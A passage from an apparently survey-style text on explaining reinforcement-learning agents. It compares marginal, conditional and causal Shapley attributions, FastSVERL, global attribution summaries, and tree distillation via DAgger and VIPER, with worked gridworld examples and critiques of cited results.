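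If the network ignored the arrow and used only the distance, the marginal attributions would swap to 0 for direction and 0.5 for distance, while the conditional attributions would still be 0.25 each. Only the marginal attributions can show which part of the sign the network uses, but computing them requires querying the network about signs that don't exist.

### Impossible states and unused features

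The robot on the three-by-three grid shows what can go wrong with such queries. Suppose we want to explain why it goes up from the start, (1, 1). To measure the row's contribution on its own, the marginal version keeps row 1 and draws the column from the squares the robot visits. A quarter of these draws put the robot in the pit, and another quarter put it on the goal. Episodes end in both squares, so the robot never chooses an action there and isn't trained to prefer one, but its network still outputs something. If it outputs "up" in both squares, the column gets an attribution of 0 and the row gets 0.75. If it outputs another action in both, the column gets 0.25 and the row gets 0.5.

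The conditional version gives 0.125 to the column and 0.625 to the row in either case. This is more stable, but it isn't clearly right. If the network's rule is to go up whenever the row is 1, the column has no influence. The column still gets credit because the robot goes up from half of the squares it visits in column 1, but from only a quarter of all the squares it visits.

People have also long disagreed about whether explanations of classifiers should assign importance to features the classifier doesn't use, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the "indirect influence" debate. For example, a lender's model might ignore ethnicity but use postcodes, which are related to it. Someone checking for discrimination may want the explanation to assign importance to ethnicity, since the decisions reflect it.

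Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that the conditional approach is causally unsound and recommends the marginal one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) considers both useful. It notes that marginal values are much simpler to estimate and can show whether a model depends on a person's weight or on their body mass index, although the two are closely related. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice depends on the application, having found that one version worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery.

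Practice is divided too. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional definition as standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal one. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues observed that earlier studies of agents had used the SHAP package and so had implicitly assumed that features are independent. An agent's position, speed and distance from a goal are seldom independent of one another.

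Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version for agents for two reasons. An action in an impossible state is hard to interpret, and neural networks tend to use all their inputs at least a little, so truly unused features are rare. The example of the robot in the pit supports the first reason, but the second is weaker because a feature that the network barely uses can still get a large conditional attribution. Beechey and colleagues also prove that, of all policies that use only the known features, the conditional one comes closest on average to the original policy's action probabilities, measured by squared error. It is therefore a good model of an agent that guesses sensibly, but a trained network with a broken sensor may not do so.

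A broken sensor can produce an impossible combination, such as a left arrow with 10 miles. An engineer who worries about such faults needs to know how the network responds to them, so marginal queries are relevant.

*RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise that fills in missing values as the marginal version does but excludes unrealistic combinations. On the robot's grid, this rules out the pit and the goal, and if the network outputs "up" whenever the row is 1, the column correctly gets 0. But on the road signs, it rules out every combination that could separate the arrow from the distance, so both get 0.25 again. With real data, the method needs a classifier to identify realistic combinations, and the classifier's mistakes affect the explanation.

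People may also prefer a method for reasons other than accuracy. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts rated one variant the clearest, although it samples each missing feature separately and so creates even more impossible inputs than the ordinary marginal version.

### Causal SHAP on a robot arm

Neither version takes account of which features cause which. If a robot's elbow bends, its gripper moves too, so the elbow can affect the policy's output directly, through its own reading, and indirectly, through the gripper's position. Heskes and colleagues proposed Causal SHAP in 2020 to include both effects. Its characteristic function is

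v(C) = expected output given do(s_C)

where "do" means that someone sets the known features to their values instead of merely observing them. Setting the elbow's angle changes the likely position of the gripper. Setting a feature doesn't change the features that cause it.

Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared Causal SHAP with Kernel SHAP on a real robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. Its policy observes eight features:

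- the angles of three joints
- how far the gripper is open
- the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever
- the lever's current angle and its target angle.

The policy has four outputs, one to move each joint and one to open or close the gripper. Remman and colleagues recorded 15 test episodes and explained three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. They used the episodes they didn't explain as reference data. Causal SHAP also needed a causal order. They put the target angle first, then the joints, then the gripper's opening and the distances, and finally the lever's angle.

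While the arm was pushing, both methods ranked the gripper's opening as least important for moving the joints. The main difference was that Causal SHAP generally assigned more importance to the joint angles, while Kernel SHAP assigned more to the distances. When the arm was pulling, the two distances accounted for over half of Kernel SHAP's total for three of the four outputs. The joint angles and the distances contain much of the same information about where the arm is, so the methods mostly differed in how they divided importance between them.

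Remman and colleagues argue that Causal SHAP agrees better with human intuition, because the policy controls the joints directly and needs their positions. But much of the difference probably comes from the order they chose for the features, since earlier features get credit for their effects on later ones. At the moment of grasping, Causal SHAP gave its lowest overall attribution to the lever's angle. They call this curious, because the arm needs the lever's location to grasp it, and suggest that some of the angle's credit went to features earlier in the order. Nobody knows the correct attributions for this arm, so the experiment can't show which method is more accurate.

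The software also forced them to describe the arm in ways they knew to be doubtful. They had to give the target angle a place in the order, even though it doesn't affect any other feature. This seems to have done little harm, since the target angle got about the same attribution from both methods. The order also implied that the joint angles affect how far the gripper is open, which isn't necessarily true. Even with better software, each new task would need someone who knows its causal structure, so Causal SHAP is less task-independent than the other versions, though this knowledge is often easy to get for a robot arm.

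### The reference states depend on the policy

Because an agent's reference states come from its own behaviour, an attribution can change when the agent starts to act differently somewhere else. The robot from the earlier grid always goes right at (2, 2), and so does the dithering robot, which differs only in sometimes going left at the start. Their conditional attributions for going right at (2, 2) are:

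| | Probability of going right with nothing known | Attribution to column | Attribution to row |
|---|---|---|---|
| First robot | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Dithering robot | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

The dithering robot spends more time at the start, where it never goes right. This lowers the average from which the attributions are measured, so both features appear to matter more at (2, 2). A developer who compares attributions before and after retraining could mistake this for a change in how the agent decides at (2, 2). Using the same reference states for both policies avoids the problem, but then at least one agent's attributions depend partly on states it rarely visits.

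*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) calculated SHAP values for three agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. One agent, an extreme case, took the same action throughout its recorded games, and its attributions were negligible. If the output never varies across the reference states, no feature can get credit for changing it. The agent might still act differently in a state outside those games.

The conditional version can't explain such a state if the agent never visits it. The first robot never enters the top row, so no reference state has row 3, and the formula has nothing to average. This is a serious limitation for someone who must approve an agent for use. The marginal version gives an answer there, though it may rely on impossible combinations of feature values.

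### A missing feature can change later states

An agent that lacks a feature may take a different action and end up in a different state. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent starts in the left or right square of the bottom row. From the right square, it can go straight up to the goal in three moves. From the left square, a barrier blocks the way up, so it must go right first, which makes four moves. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return from the left square is −4 + 10 = 6.

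Across all its steps, the agent goes up six times out of seven. If it knows neither coordinate in the left-hand square, it therefore goes right with probability 1/7. Going up leaves it where it was, still without its coordinates, so it needs seven tries on average to get out. The expected return is −7 − 3 + 10 = 0. Knowing only its row would raise the probability of going right to 1/3 and the return to 4, while knowing only its column would raise the return to 6, the same as knowing both. The outcome attributions are 4 for the column and 2 for the row.

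These numbers depend on how long the features stay hidden. SVERL hides them whenever the agent is in the state being explained. The return would fall only from 6 to about 5.1 if they were hidden for one decision, but to −0.5 if they were hidden in every square.

The calculation also assumes that the agent learns nothing from failing. A person who hit the barrier once would realise they were in the left-hand square. SVERL's agent still goes right with probability 1/7, because it acts only on its current input.

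### Memory and partial observation

Many real agents do use information from earlier steps. Saulières defines a partially observable problem as one in which the agent receives only partial information about the state, called an observation. A camera, for example, doesn't show what is behind a wall. Agents for such problems often use a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next.

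An agent with memory can still know a feature that is hidden from its present input. For example, a robot that remembers being in column 2 and then moving right can work out that it is now in column 3. An explainer that hides only the current reading might therefore show the column as unimportant, even if the robot relies on it throughout the episode. To remove the information completely, the explainer would have to hide the column at earlier steps as well, but the robot might then have acted differently and never reached its current square.

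Memory also makes missing values harder to fill in. The marginal version may combine the present observation with a memory from another episode, which creates another kind of impossible state. The conditional version requires past episodes that match everything known so far, and long histories rarely match. A user could treat the whole memory as one feature, but a large attribution to it would show only that something in the past mattered.

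One solution is to include the past in the state. The Ms. Pac-Man agents that Qian and colleagues studied receive four successive frames, which gives them a short memory, but a ghost hidden in one frame may still be visible in the other three. In Mastermind, the state contains every earlier guess and clue as a separate feature, so an attribution can refer to a particular clue. This works because the game is short, though even a version with four-letter codes and six guesses needs 36 features.

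Beechey and Şimşek say their faster version of SVERL applies to partially observable settings. Their experiments use gridworlds and Mastermind, where the current state contains everything the agent needs, so they don't test it on a policy that has its own memory.

### The cost of exact values

An agent with *n* features has 2ⁿ feature subsets, and computing the conditional function for each subset may require averaging over every state. The computation needed for one exact explanation therefore grows with 2ⁿ times the number of states. The table shows how quickly this becomes impractical.

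| Task | Features | States | Subsets × states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind, two letters and two guesses | 8 | 53 | 13,568 |
| Minesweeper, four by four | 16 | about 175,000 | about 11.5 billion |
| Mastermind, four letters and six guesses | 36 | at least 280 billion | about 2 × 10²² |

For explaining one action in Minesweeper, the total is at most 65,536 subsets times about 175,000 states, since many states don't match the known values. Explaining the return in every state would take about 11.5 billion separate expected returns. Beechey and colleagues estimated the returns they needed by running the agent many times and describe Minesweeper as close to the feasible limit of exact Shapley calculations.

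Random sampling reduces the computation, but the conditional version also needs states that match the known values. Exact matches are rare when the features are continuous, such as speeds. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) instead uses the training examples that are most similar when only the known features are compared. Other methods train a model to estimate the missing values, but according to *ExplainerPFN* (2026), attributions inherit this model's errors. Sampling must also be repeated for each new state and whenever the agent's policy changes.

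### FastSVERL: learning to estimate the attributions

Beechey and Şimşek's method, FastSVERL, trains neural networks to estimate the attributions for all the states an agent visits. To explain the agent's actions, it works in three steps:

1. **Learn the characteristic function.** Take a visited state, hide a random set of features behind a marker, and train a network to predict the policy's action probabilities for the full state.
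2. **Learn the Shapley values.** Train another network to output one number per feature, so that the numbers for any known set add up to the change that the set causes.
3. **Correct the total.** Divide any remaining error equally among the features, so that the attributions satisfy the efficiency axiom.

The characteristic network can't predict every action correctly, because different states look the same once some features are hidden. For the three-by-three grid, its training data would show the robot going right in two of the three squares it visits in row 2. The prediction with the smallest squared error is then 2/3, which is the conditional value. The marker isn't a problem here because this network, unlike the agent's own, learns what the marker means.

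The Shapley network minimises the average of

[ v(C) − v(nothing known) − Σ φ_i ]²

where the sum runs over the known features and φ_i is the network's estimate for feature *i*. FastSVERL samples the subsets in proportion to Kernel SHAP's weights. Suppose the network's estimates for going up from the start are 0.10 for the column and 0.59 for the row. They should add up to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 but fall short by 0.06, so the correction adds 0.03 to each. The results, 0.13 and 0.62, are close to the exact 0.125 and 0.625.

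Explaining the return requires another network. This network takes the state to explain and the set of known features as input, and learns to predict the resulting expected return. It replaces billions of separate calculations and can learn from new runs of the agent or from stored experience.

Stored experience is useful when new runs are expensive or dangerous, but older versions of the policy produced much of it. FastSVERL therefore gives each stored step a weight:

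weight = probability of the action under the present policy ÷ its probability under the policy that took it

If the current policy would take the action with probability 0.8 and the old one took it with probability 0.4, the step gets twice the weight. This correction is rough because it compares how likely each policy is to take the action, but not how often each reaches the state. It also can't supply states that are missing from the stored data.

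### How well FastSVERL works

Beechey and Şimşek first tested accuracy in the smallest Mastermind game, where they could calculate the exact values. For outcome explanations, all the networks had mean squared errors below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 in the original units, which would be large for an action attribution like the 0.25 at the road junction. Networks trained on another network's estimates were less accurate than those trained on exact values, because errors carry over from one step to the next.

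In a version with 15 features and over 100,000 states, exact values for actions and predicted returns could still be calculated, and FastSVERL again approximated them well. Exact values for the actual return were already infeasible to calculate.

In tests on grids with different numbers of dimensions, the number of training updates needed to reach a fixed error rose with the number of states but hardly changed with the number of features. This is encouraging because the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features.

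In the largest experiments, Mastermind grew from 24 features and at least 43 million states to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. For explanations of actions, the characteristic network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million updates in each version, and the Shapley network needed 0.7 to 0.8 million. These figures show that training converges, but they don't establish that the attributions are correct, because the Shapley network learns to match the characteristic network, including its mistakes, and nobody can calculate the exact values for comparison.

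The assignment of credit looks sensible in a single example from the largest game. Three recent guesses had narrowed the code down to one B and three Cs in some order, and they got most of the credit for the agent's next move. An earlier guess that had become redundant got almost none, as did the empty rows.

When FastSVERL had to learn from the agent's old training data, the weights reduced the error, but fresh data from the final policy gave better results. In a small gridworld, the weights helped only after Beechey and Şimşek rescaled them to add up to 1 in each batch. Without rescaling, the weights made the estimates worse than using no weights.

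FastSVERL can also update its explanations while the agent is learning. When the agent improved quickly, errors rose sharply with one or two explanation updates for every policy update, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. This could help developers follow an agent through training, though it requires considerable computing.

Beechey and Şimşek reduced that computation for explanations of actions and predicted returns. They removed the characteristic network and gave the Shapley network the policy's output in one randomly chosen matching state at a time. Individual outputs are noisy, but they average out to the right value over many updates. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact characteristic values. It helped little with explanations of the actual return, where most of the computation goes into estimating returns.

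To explain actions, FastSVERL needs only the policy's outputs and a record of visited states, so it doesn't depend on how the agent learned. But its networks must be trained for each agent, whereas Kernel SHAP can query a policy immediately. FastSVERL also hasn't been tested on continuous states, such as a drone's speed and position, where stored experience covers only a tiny part of the possible states. Beechey and Şimşek identify this as a key challenge and suggest learning a model of the states the agent visits. They also call for user studies, since they haven't tested whether the explanations help anyone understand an agent.

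## Global explanation by combining attributions from many states

Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL lets a developer estimate attributions for every state an agent visits, but there can be thousands of them, too many for a person to read. Beechey and colleagues warn that showing the attributions for many individual states makes an agent harder to understand. The simplest remedy is to combine the attributions into one number per feature, or to plot them.

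### Two kinds of average

Let φ_i(s) be the attribution to feature *i* in state *s*, and p(s) the occupancy distribution. The two obvious summaries are

signed mean = Σ p(s) φ_i(s)

mean absolute value = Σ p(s) |φ_i(s)|

In practice, the user records some episodes and averages over the steps, because the agent visits each state in proportion to p(s).

The robot on the three-by-three grid visits four squares equally often. These are its conditional attributions for the probability of going right:

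| Square | Policy's action | Attribution to column | Attribution to row |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | up | 0 | −0.50 |
| (1, 2) | right | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| (2, 2) | right | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| (3, 2) | down | −0.58 | 0.08 |
| Signed mean | | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Beechey and colleagues prove that the signed mean is always zero, whatever the feature or policy, when conditional attributions explain an action's probability or a predicted return. Given only its column, for example, the robot goes right with probability 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 0 in the four squares, which averages 1/2. Given only its row, it does so with probability 0, 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3, which also averages 1/2. Learning a feature raises the probability in some squares and lowers it in others by the same total amount, so the feature's average contribution is zero. With marginal attributions, a single feature's signed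 mean can differ from zero, but the signed means of all the features still sum to zero if the same states serve as the reference.

People therefore mostly use the mean absolute value. In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues plot this mean for each of 16 features in Ms. Pac-Man, using 1,000 recorded episodes per agent. Those features are unnamed outputs of a neural network that compresses the screen, so a long bar shows that a feature matters but not what it measures.

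Even with named features, the mean absolute value leaves out most of the policy. The robot's values, 0.29 and 0.25, suggest that column and row matter about equally, but they don't show that the robot stops going right at column 3 or that it never goes right from row 1. Plotting each attribution against the feature's value preserves more of the policy. The column's attributions are 0 and 0.17 in column 1, 0.42 in column 2 and −0.58 in column 3, and a reader could guess much of the rule from these. But this requires a separate plot for each feature and action, and the plot for the column doesn't show that the row determines whether the attribution in column 1 is 0 or 0.17.

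### Cancellation and rare emergencies

In the road-sign task, the attribution to distance for the predicted return is −0.25 at the first junction and +0.25 at the second. The car visits both equally often, so the signed mean is 0 and distance looks irrelevant. The mean absolute value, 0.25, is the right size but doesn't show that a long distance lowers the prediction and a short one raises it. Averaging separately for each distance would show both effects. Beechey and colleagues suggest averaging over only particular states or feature values as future work.

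Rare events are a harder problem, because taking absolute values doesn't help. Suppose a driving agent's pedestrian sensor gets an attribution of 1.0 for braking in an emergency, which happens once in 1,000 steps, and 0 otherwise. Its mean attribution and mean absolute attribution are both 0.001. Another feature that changes the probability of braking by 0.01 on each ordinary step has a mean absolute attribution of about 0.01, so it would appear about ten times as important as the pedestrian sensor. The recording may also miss the emergency. If emergencies occur independently, 37% of 1,000-step recordings contain none.

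One could give more weight to states where a wrong action is costly:

weighted mean = Σ p(s) w(s) |φ_i(s)| ÷ Σ p(s) w(s)

The weight w(s) might be the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in state s. If the gap is 1,000 in an emergency and 1 elsewhere, emergencies account for half the total weight. The sensor's average then rises to 0.5, and the other feature's falls to 0.005.

The ranking is now more sensible, but the weights depend on Q-values, which may be unavailable or inaccurate, especially in rare states. If the reward understates the harm of hitting someone, the weights will too. The weighted average also reveals little about ordinary driving. Reporting emergencies and ordinary driving separately avoids these difficulties if someone can define an emergency. Neither approach helps if the recording contains no emergencies.

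### Hiding a feature in every state

Averages of action attributions don't measure how much a feature contributes to the return. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues proposed global SVERL-P for this purpose, where P stands for performance. They imagine someone who wants to know which of a self-driving car's observations matter most, so as to improve those parts of the road system. The characteristic function is

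v_global(C, s) = expected return from *s* when the agent knows only C in every state

and the global attribution averages the resulting Shapley values over the states the agent visits:

Φ_i = Σ p(s) φ_i(v_global, s)

Unlike SVERL's local version, its global version hides features in every state, so the agent's mistakes can accumulate. It resembles SAGE but uses the return instead of the model's loss, so it doesn't need labels for the correct actions.

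Beechey and colleagues tested this method on Gridworld-B, the small grid with a barrier, where the agent goes right from the bottom-left square and up everywhere else. They report a global contribution of 1.43 for the column (x) and 0.64 for the row (y).

| Square | Share of steps | Return knowing both | Column only | Row only | Neither | Attribution to column | Attribution to row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
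| Bottom left | 1/7 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 2/7 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right, second row | 2/7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Right, third row | 2/7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The column matters more because the agent can choose the correct action from the column alone. It visits only one square in the left column, where it should go right, and it should go up from every square in the right column. The two bottom squares share a row but require different actions. Knowing the row still helps in the bottom-left square, where it raises the probability of going right from 1/7 to 1/3. In the bottom-right square, knowing the row makes the wrong move more likely, but it also prevents mistakes farther up, and the two effects cancel.

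The weighted averages calculated from the table are 0.86 for the column and 0.36 for the row, not the published 1.43 and 0.64. Swapping the two bottom squares' shares of steps gives exactly the published figures, so those figures probably contain a mistake. With either set of averages, the column contributes more than twice as much as the row.

Averaging SVERL's local outcome attributions over the same squares gives 0.71 and 0.29. These are lower because the local version hides features in one square at a time. Unlike the averages for actions and predictions, these averages don't have to be zero, but Beechey and colleagues say it is unclear whether they provide useful insight.

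The result also depends on which states are averaged. Beechey and colleagues reject averaging over starting states because it overemphasises those states and is less useful in tasks that never end. In a task with episodes, however, that average is easier to interpret. The Gridworld-B agent earns an average of 6.5 per episode when it sees both features and 3 when it sees neither. The column accounts for 2.5 of the 3.5 difference and the row for 1. The occupancy average can't be read as a breakdown of the reward lost per episode, because it counts the same later mistake again from each state along the route.

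Global SVERL-P accounts for stakes without separate weights. If an agent without its pedestrian sensor loses 100 points in every emergency, those points come off its return, however rarely it needs the sensor. But measuring this loss requires running the agent without the sensor, which in practice takes a simulator that includes emergencies. The result is also only one number per feature, which doesn't show when or how the agent uses that feature.

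An input's global attribution also doesn't always show whether it can be removed. Suppose two road detectors always give the same reading and the traffic lights need at least one of them. Each gets half the credit, although the city could switch off either one without lowering the return. To decide whether to repair a broken detector, the city should compare the return with and without that detector while all the others work.

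### From attributions to a decision rule

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, go further and turn the attributions into a rule that people can read and run. Their method has five steps:

1. Record the states that a trained agent visits and calculate a Shapley vector for each, which lists the attributions to all its features.
2. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions. They use k-means, a standard algorithm that places each vector in the cluster with the nearest centre.
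3. For each pair of clusters, find boundary points that are equally far from both centres.
4. Look up the original states that correspond to those points.
5. Fit a linear formula to these boundary states. The agent's rule is to take one action when the formula is positive and the other when it isn't.

The theory behind this relies on the efficiency axiom. Suppose an agent has two actions, coded 0 and 1, and chooses each half the time. Its attributions must add up to +0.5 when it chooses 1 and −0.5 when it chooses 0. The Shapley vectors therefore lie on two parallel planes, and Li and colleagues prove that a unique boundary surface separates them.

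This proof establishes less than the method needs. The sum of the attributions only identifies the action the agent chose, which can also be found by querying the policy once. A flat boundary between Shapley vectors also doesn't guarantee a flat boundary between states. For example, if an agent pushes right only when its cart is near the middle of the track, its Shapley vectors still lie on two separate planes, but no linear formula in the cart's position describes what it does. If every recorded vector lies on one of the planes, a point halfway between them doesn't correspond to any recorded state. Li and colleagues don't specify which state the lookup should return for such a point.

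They tested the method on CartPole and MountainCar with agents trained by DQN, PPO and A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm. For CartPole, they recorded 100 episodes per agent. The rule for the PPO agent is to push left if

−0.193 × position − 0.523 × speed − angle − rotation speed + 0.0014 > 0

and to push right otherwise. Suppose the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right but is swinging left at 0.1 radians per second. The formula gives about 0.05, so the cart pushes left, because the pole is already swinging back. All three rules earned the maximum return of 500 in a test of 10 episodes.

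In MountainCar, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out, and loses one point per step. Over 10 episodes, the rules for PPO and A2C earned higher returns than the original agents, and the rule for DQN earned slightly less. All three rules had more consistent returns than the agents they came from. The project's web page, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Shapley Values*, reports a 23% reduction in variance.

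There is a problem with two of the MountainCar rules, however. For PPO, the published rule is to accelerate left if

0.35 × position − speed − 0.3 > 0

and right otherwise. In the standard version of the task, position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6 and speed from −0.07 to 0.07, so the formula is never positive and the car always accelerates right. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill that way. The car would score −200, the worst possible return, whereas the published chart runs only from −180 to −80. The A2C rule has the same fault. Either Li and colleagues rescaled the features or they tested different rules from the ones they printed. The project's page gives this PPO rule as an example of a policy that people can validate, and it is indeed easy to check.

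Later versions have gradually dropped the distinctive part of the method. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the method to Atari games, where agents have more than two actions. A boundary point may then lie near several clusters, so its position doesn't determine which action it should stand for. They therefore labelled each point with the action the agent would take in the corresponding state. In addition to linear formulas, they fitted decision trees and logistic regression, which predicts a probability for each action.

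Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, which produced 36 boundary points. That is an average of four examples per action, in a game where each state has 16 features. The resulting rules are also hard to understand. Their steps are easy to follow, but they don't refer to game objects such as ghosts or pills. For example, one path through a tree tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 at most 6,694.608, then chooses action 7.

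*ReShap*, published in November 2026, drops boundary points. Qian and colleagues instead fit the readable model to every recorded state and the action the agent took there. They still calculate Shapley values, but only to describe which features matter. Because the values play no part in choosing the training examples or building the rule, the method is ordinary imitation of a policy by a simpler model. Decision trees generally did better than the other two models, and linear regression, which Li's method relies on, was the weakest in most settings.

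### Explaining the agent or replacing it

A rule that earns the same return as an agent doesn't necessarily explain how the agent acts. All three CartPole agents and all three rules earn 500, so the returns can't show which rule belongs to which agent. In MountainCar, the PPO and A2C rules earned higher returns than their agents, so they must have acted differently at least some of the time. The higher return is useful if the rule will replace the agent, but the different behavior makes the rule a worse explanation. If the agent sometimes acts dangerously and the rule doesn't, a person who studies only the rule may well miss the danger.

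Li and colleagues compare the returns of the rule and the agent but don't report how often the two choose the same action. Returns are the right test for their stated aim, which is a readable policy that performs as well as the original. If the rule can replace the network, the network no longer needs to be explained. But anyone who has to approve the network itself needs evidence that the rule matches it, including in states where mistakes are serious. Beechey and colleagues raise a related objection, that simpler models in general may not represent the original agent faithfully, and they present explaining the agent directly as a way to avoid this.

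### Choosing a few states to show

Another option is to show people a few well-chosen states with their attributions, as SP-LIME does with inputs to a classifier. An exact counterpart to SP-LIME for agents would explain a sample of visited states, then choose those whose explanations together cover the most important features.

This wouldn't work well for the robot. At every square on its route except the start, column and row both get some credit, so a single square would cover both. LIME limits each explanation to a few features, which leaves others for more examples to cover, but Shapley values are seldom exactly zero.

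A better version for agents could treat credit for an action and credit against it as separate items to cover. In the table for going right, the row counts against going right only at the start, and the column counts against it only at (3, 2). The column counts in favour only at (1, 2) and (2, 2). Covering every item takes three squares, where the robot goes up, right and down, so the examples would include every action it uses. For a larger task, the selection could also favour states with high stakes.

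Nobody seems to have built a direct counterpart. Saulières divides policy summaries into four groups: 13 works that select sequences from an agent's episodes, 8 that identify critical states, 6 that use SHAP, and 2 that compare policies. Only one of these works, by Sequeira and Gervasio in 2023, appears under both sequences and SHAP. Septon and colleagues come close in another way, by selecting important states with HIGHLIGHTS and showing a reward decomposition for each. But HIGHLIGHTS chooses states by their Q-values, so two of them may have nearly the same explanation.

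## Global explanation by a readable copy of the policy

LIME fits a simple model around one input. Its global counterpart fits a simple model to the whole policy, so that people can read the copy instead of the network. Saulières counts 34 works that explain agents this way. Half use decision trees, and others use rules, short programs, equations or graphs.

A decision tree tests one state feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which names an action. This tree copies the robot on the three-by-three grid with two tests and three leaves:

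1. If the column is 3, go down.
2. Otherwise, if the row is 1, go up.
3. Otherwise, go right.

The tree gives the same action as the robot in all four squares on the robot's route. In the top row, which the robot never visits, the tree gives "right" at (1, 3) and (2, 3), while the robot would go down.

### Imitation and DAgger

The simplest way to build such a tree is behaviour cloning, which means running the trained agent (the teacher), recording the action it takes in each state, and training the tree as a classifier that predicts the action from the state.

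A tree built like this learns only from states that the teacher visits. Suppose the teacher is a driving agent that always keeps to the middle of the road. A copy that steers slightly too far left soon reaches the edge, and the records contain no examples of steering back. It will probably make another mistake there and move even farther from the recorded states.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Applied to a tree, it works as follows:

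1. Run the teacher and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Run the tree in the environment and record the states it reaches.
4. Query the teacher for the action it would have taken in each of those states.
5. Add the answers to the records, fit a new tree to all of them, and return to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the user keeps the tree that does best in a separate test. In the driving example, the copy drives to the edge of the road in step 3, and the teacher's actions in step 4 show how to get back. The first trees may be so poor that they reach states no later tree will visit, so DAgger can let the teacher choose some of the actions in early rounds.

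DAgger needs only the teacher's actions, so it works with any learning algorithm. The copy it produces covers the whole policy, and the procedure stays the same from task to task as long as the features have names. It therefore nearly has all three properties that a general explanation method would need. However, DAgger has to run unfinished copies, which make mistakes, so in practice it usually requires a simulator.

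In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 copies of published agents, using trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. DAgger produced better copies than behaviour cloning in classic control tasks such as CartPole and in MuJoCo, a simulator for robots. The copies almost always matched the original agents' performance in the classic tasks, but on average they performed worse in MuJoCo and in Atari games.

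### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V and Q are the teacher's values, and the minimum is over all actions. The weight is the return that the teacher would lose by taking the worst action once and then following its usual policy. VIPER follows the same steps as DAgger, but before fitting each tree it resamples the records so that states with higher weights appear more often.

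These are the weights for the robot:

| Square | Teacher's action | V | Lowest Q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | up | 6 | −11 | 17 |
| (1, 2) | right | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | right | 8 | −11 | 19 |
| (3, 2) | down | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Suppose a tree may contain only one test. Two such trees match the robot in three of the four squares. The first says to go down in column 3 and right everywhere else, so a robot following it drives into the pit on its first move. The second says to go up in row 1 and right everywhere else, so a robot following it gets as far as (3, 2) and then pushes against the wall. Without weights, the two trees score the same. VIPER's weighting favors the second, because its mistake has a weight of 2, while the first tree's has a weight of 17.

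The second tree also fails, because it stays at (3, 2) and loses a point per step until someone stops it. The weight doesn't reflect this because it is calculated as if the teacher takes over after one mistake. Running the tree fills the records with (3, 2), which reveals the problem, but a tree needs a second test to handle both that square and the start.

Behaviour cloning and DAgger need only the teacher's actions, but VIPER also needs Q-values. Kohler and colleagues could therefore use the weighted version with DQN agents but not with PPO agents, which don't learn Q-values. They also excluded SAC agents, whose actions are continuous.

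For agents without Q-values, Bastani and colleagues replace each action's Q-value with the logarithm of the probability the policy gives that action. If the policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the state's weight is log 49, or about 3.9. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the weight is about 0.4. VIPER can then be used with any policy that outputs probabilities, but the weight measures how strongly the policy favors an action, not how much harm a mistake would do. The weight can be as high at (3, 2), where a mistake does little harm, as at (2, 2), where one could be disastrous.

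When Q-values are available, the weights can make trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues copied a DQN agent that wins every point in Atari Pong, for a score of 21. They recorded the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's advantage over ordinary imitation may not extend to very small trees. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) found that small trees made by ordinary imitation did about as well as VIPER's. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

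### Why 99% agreement is not enough

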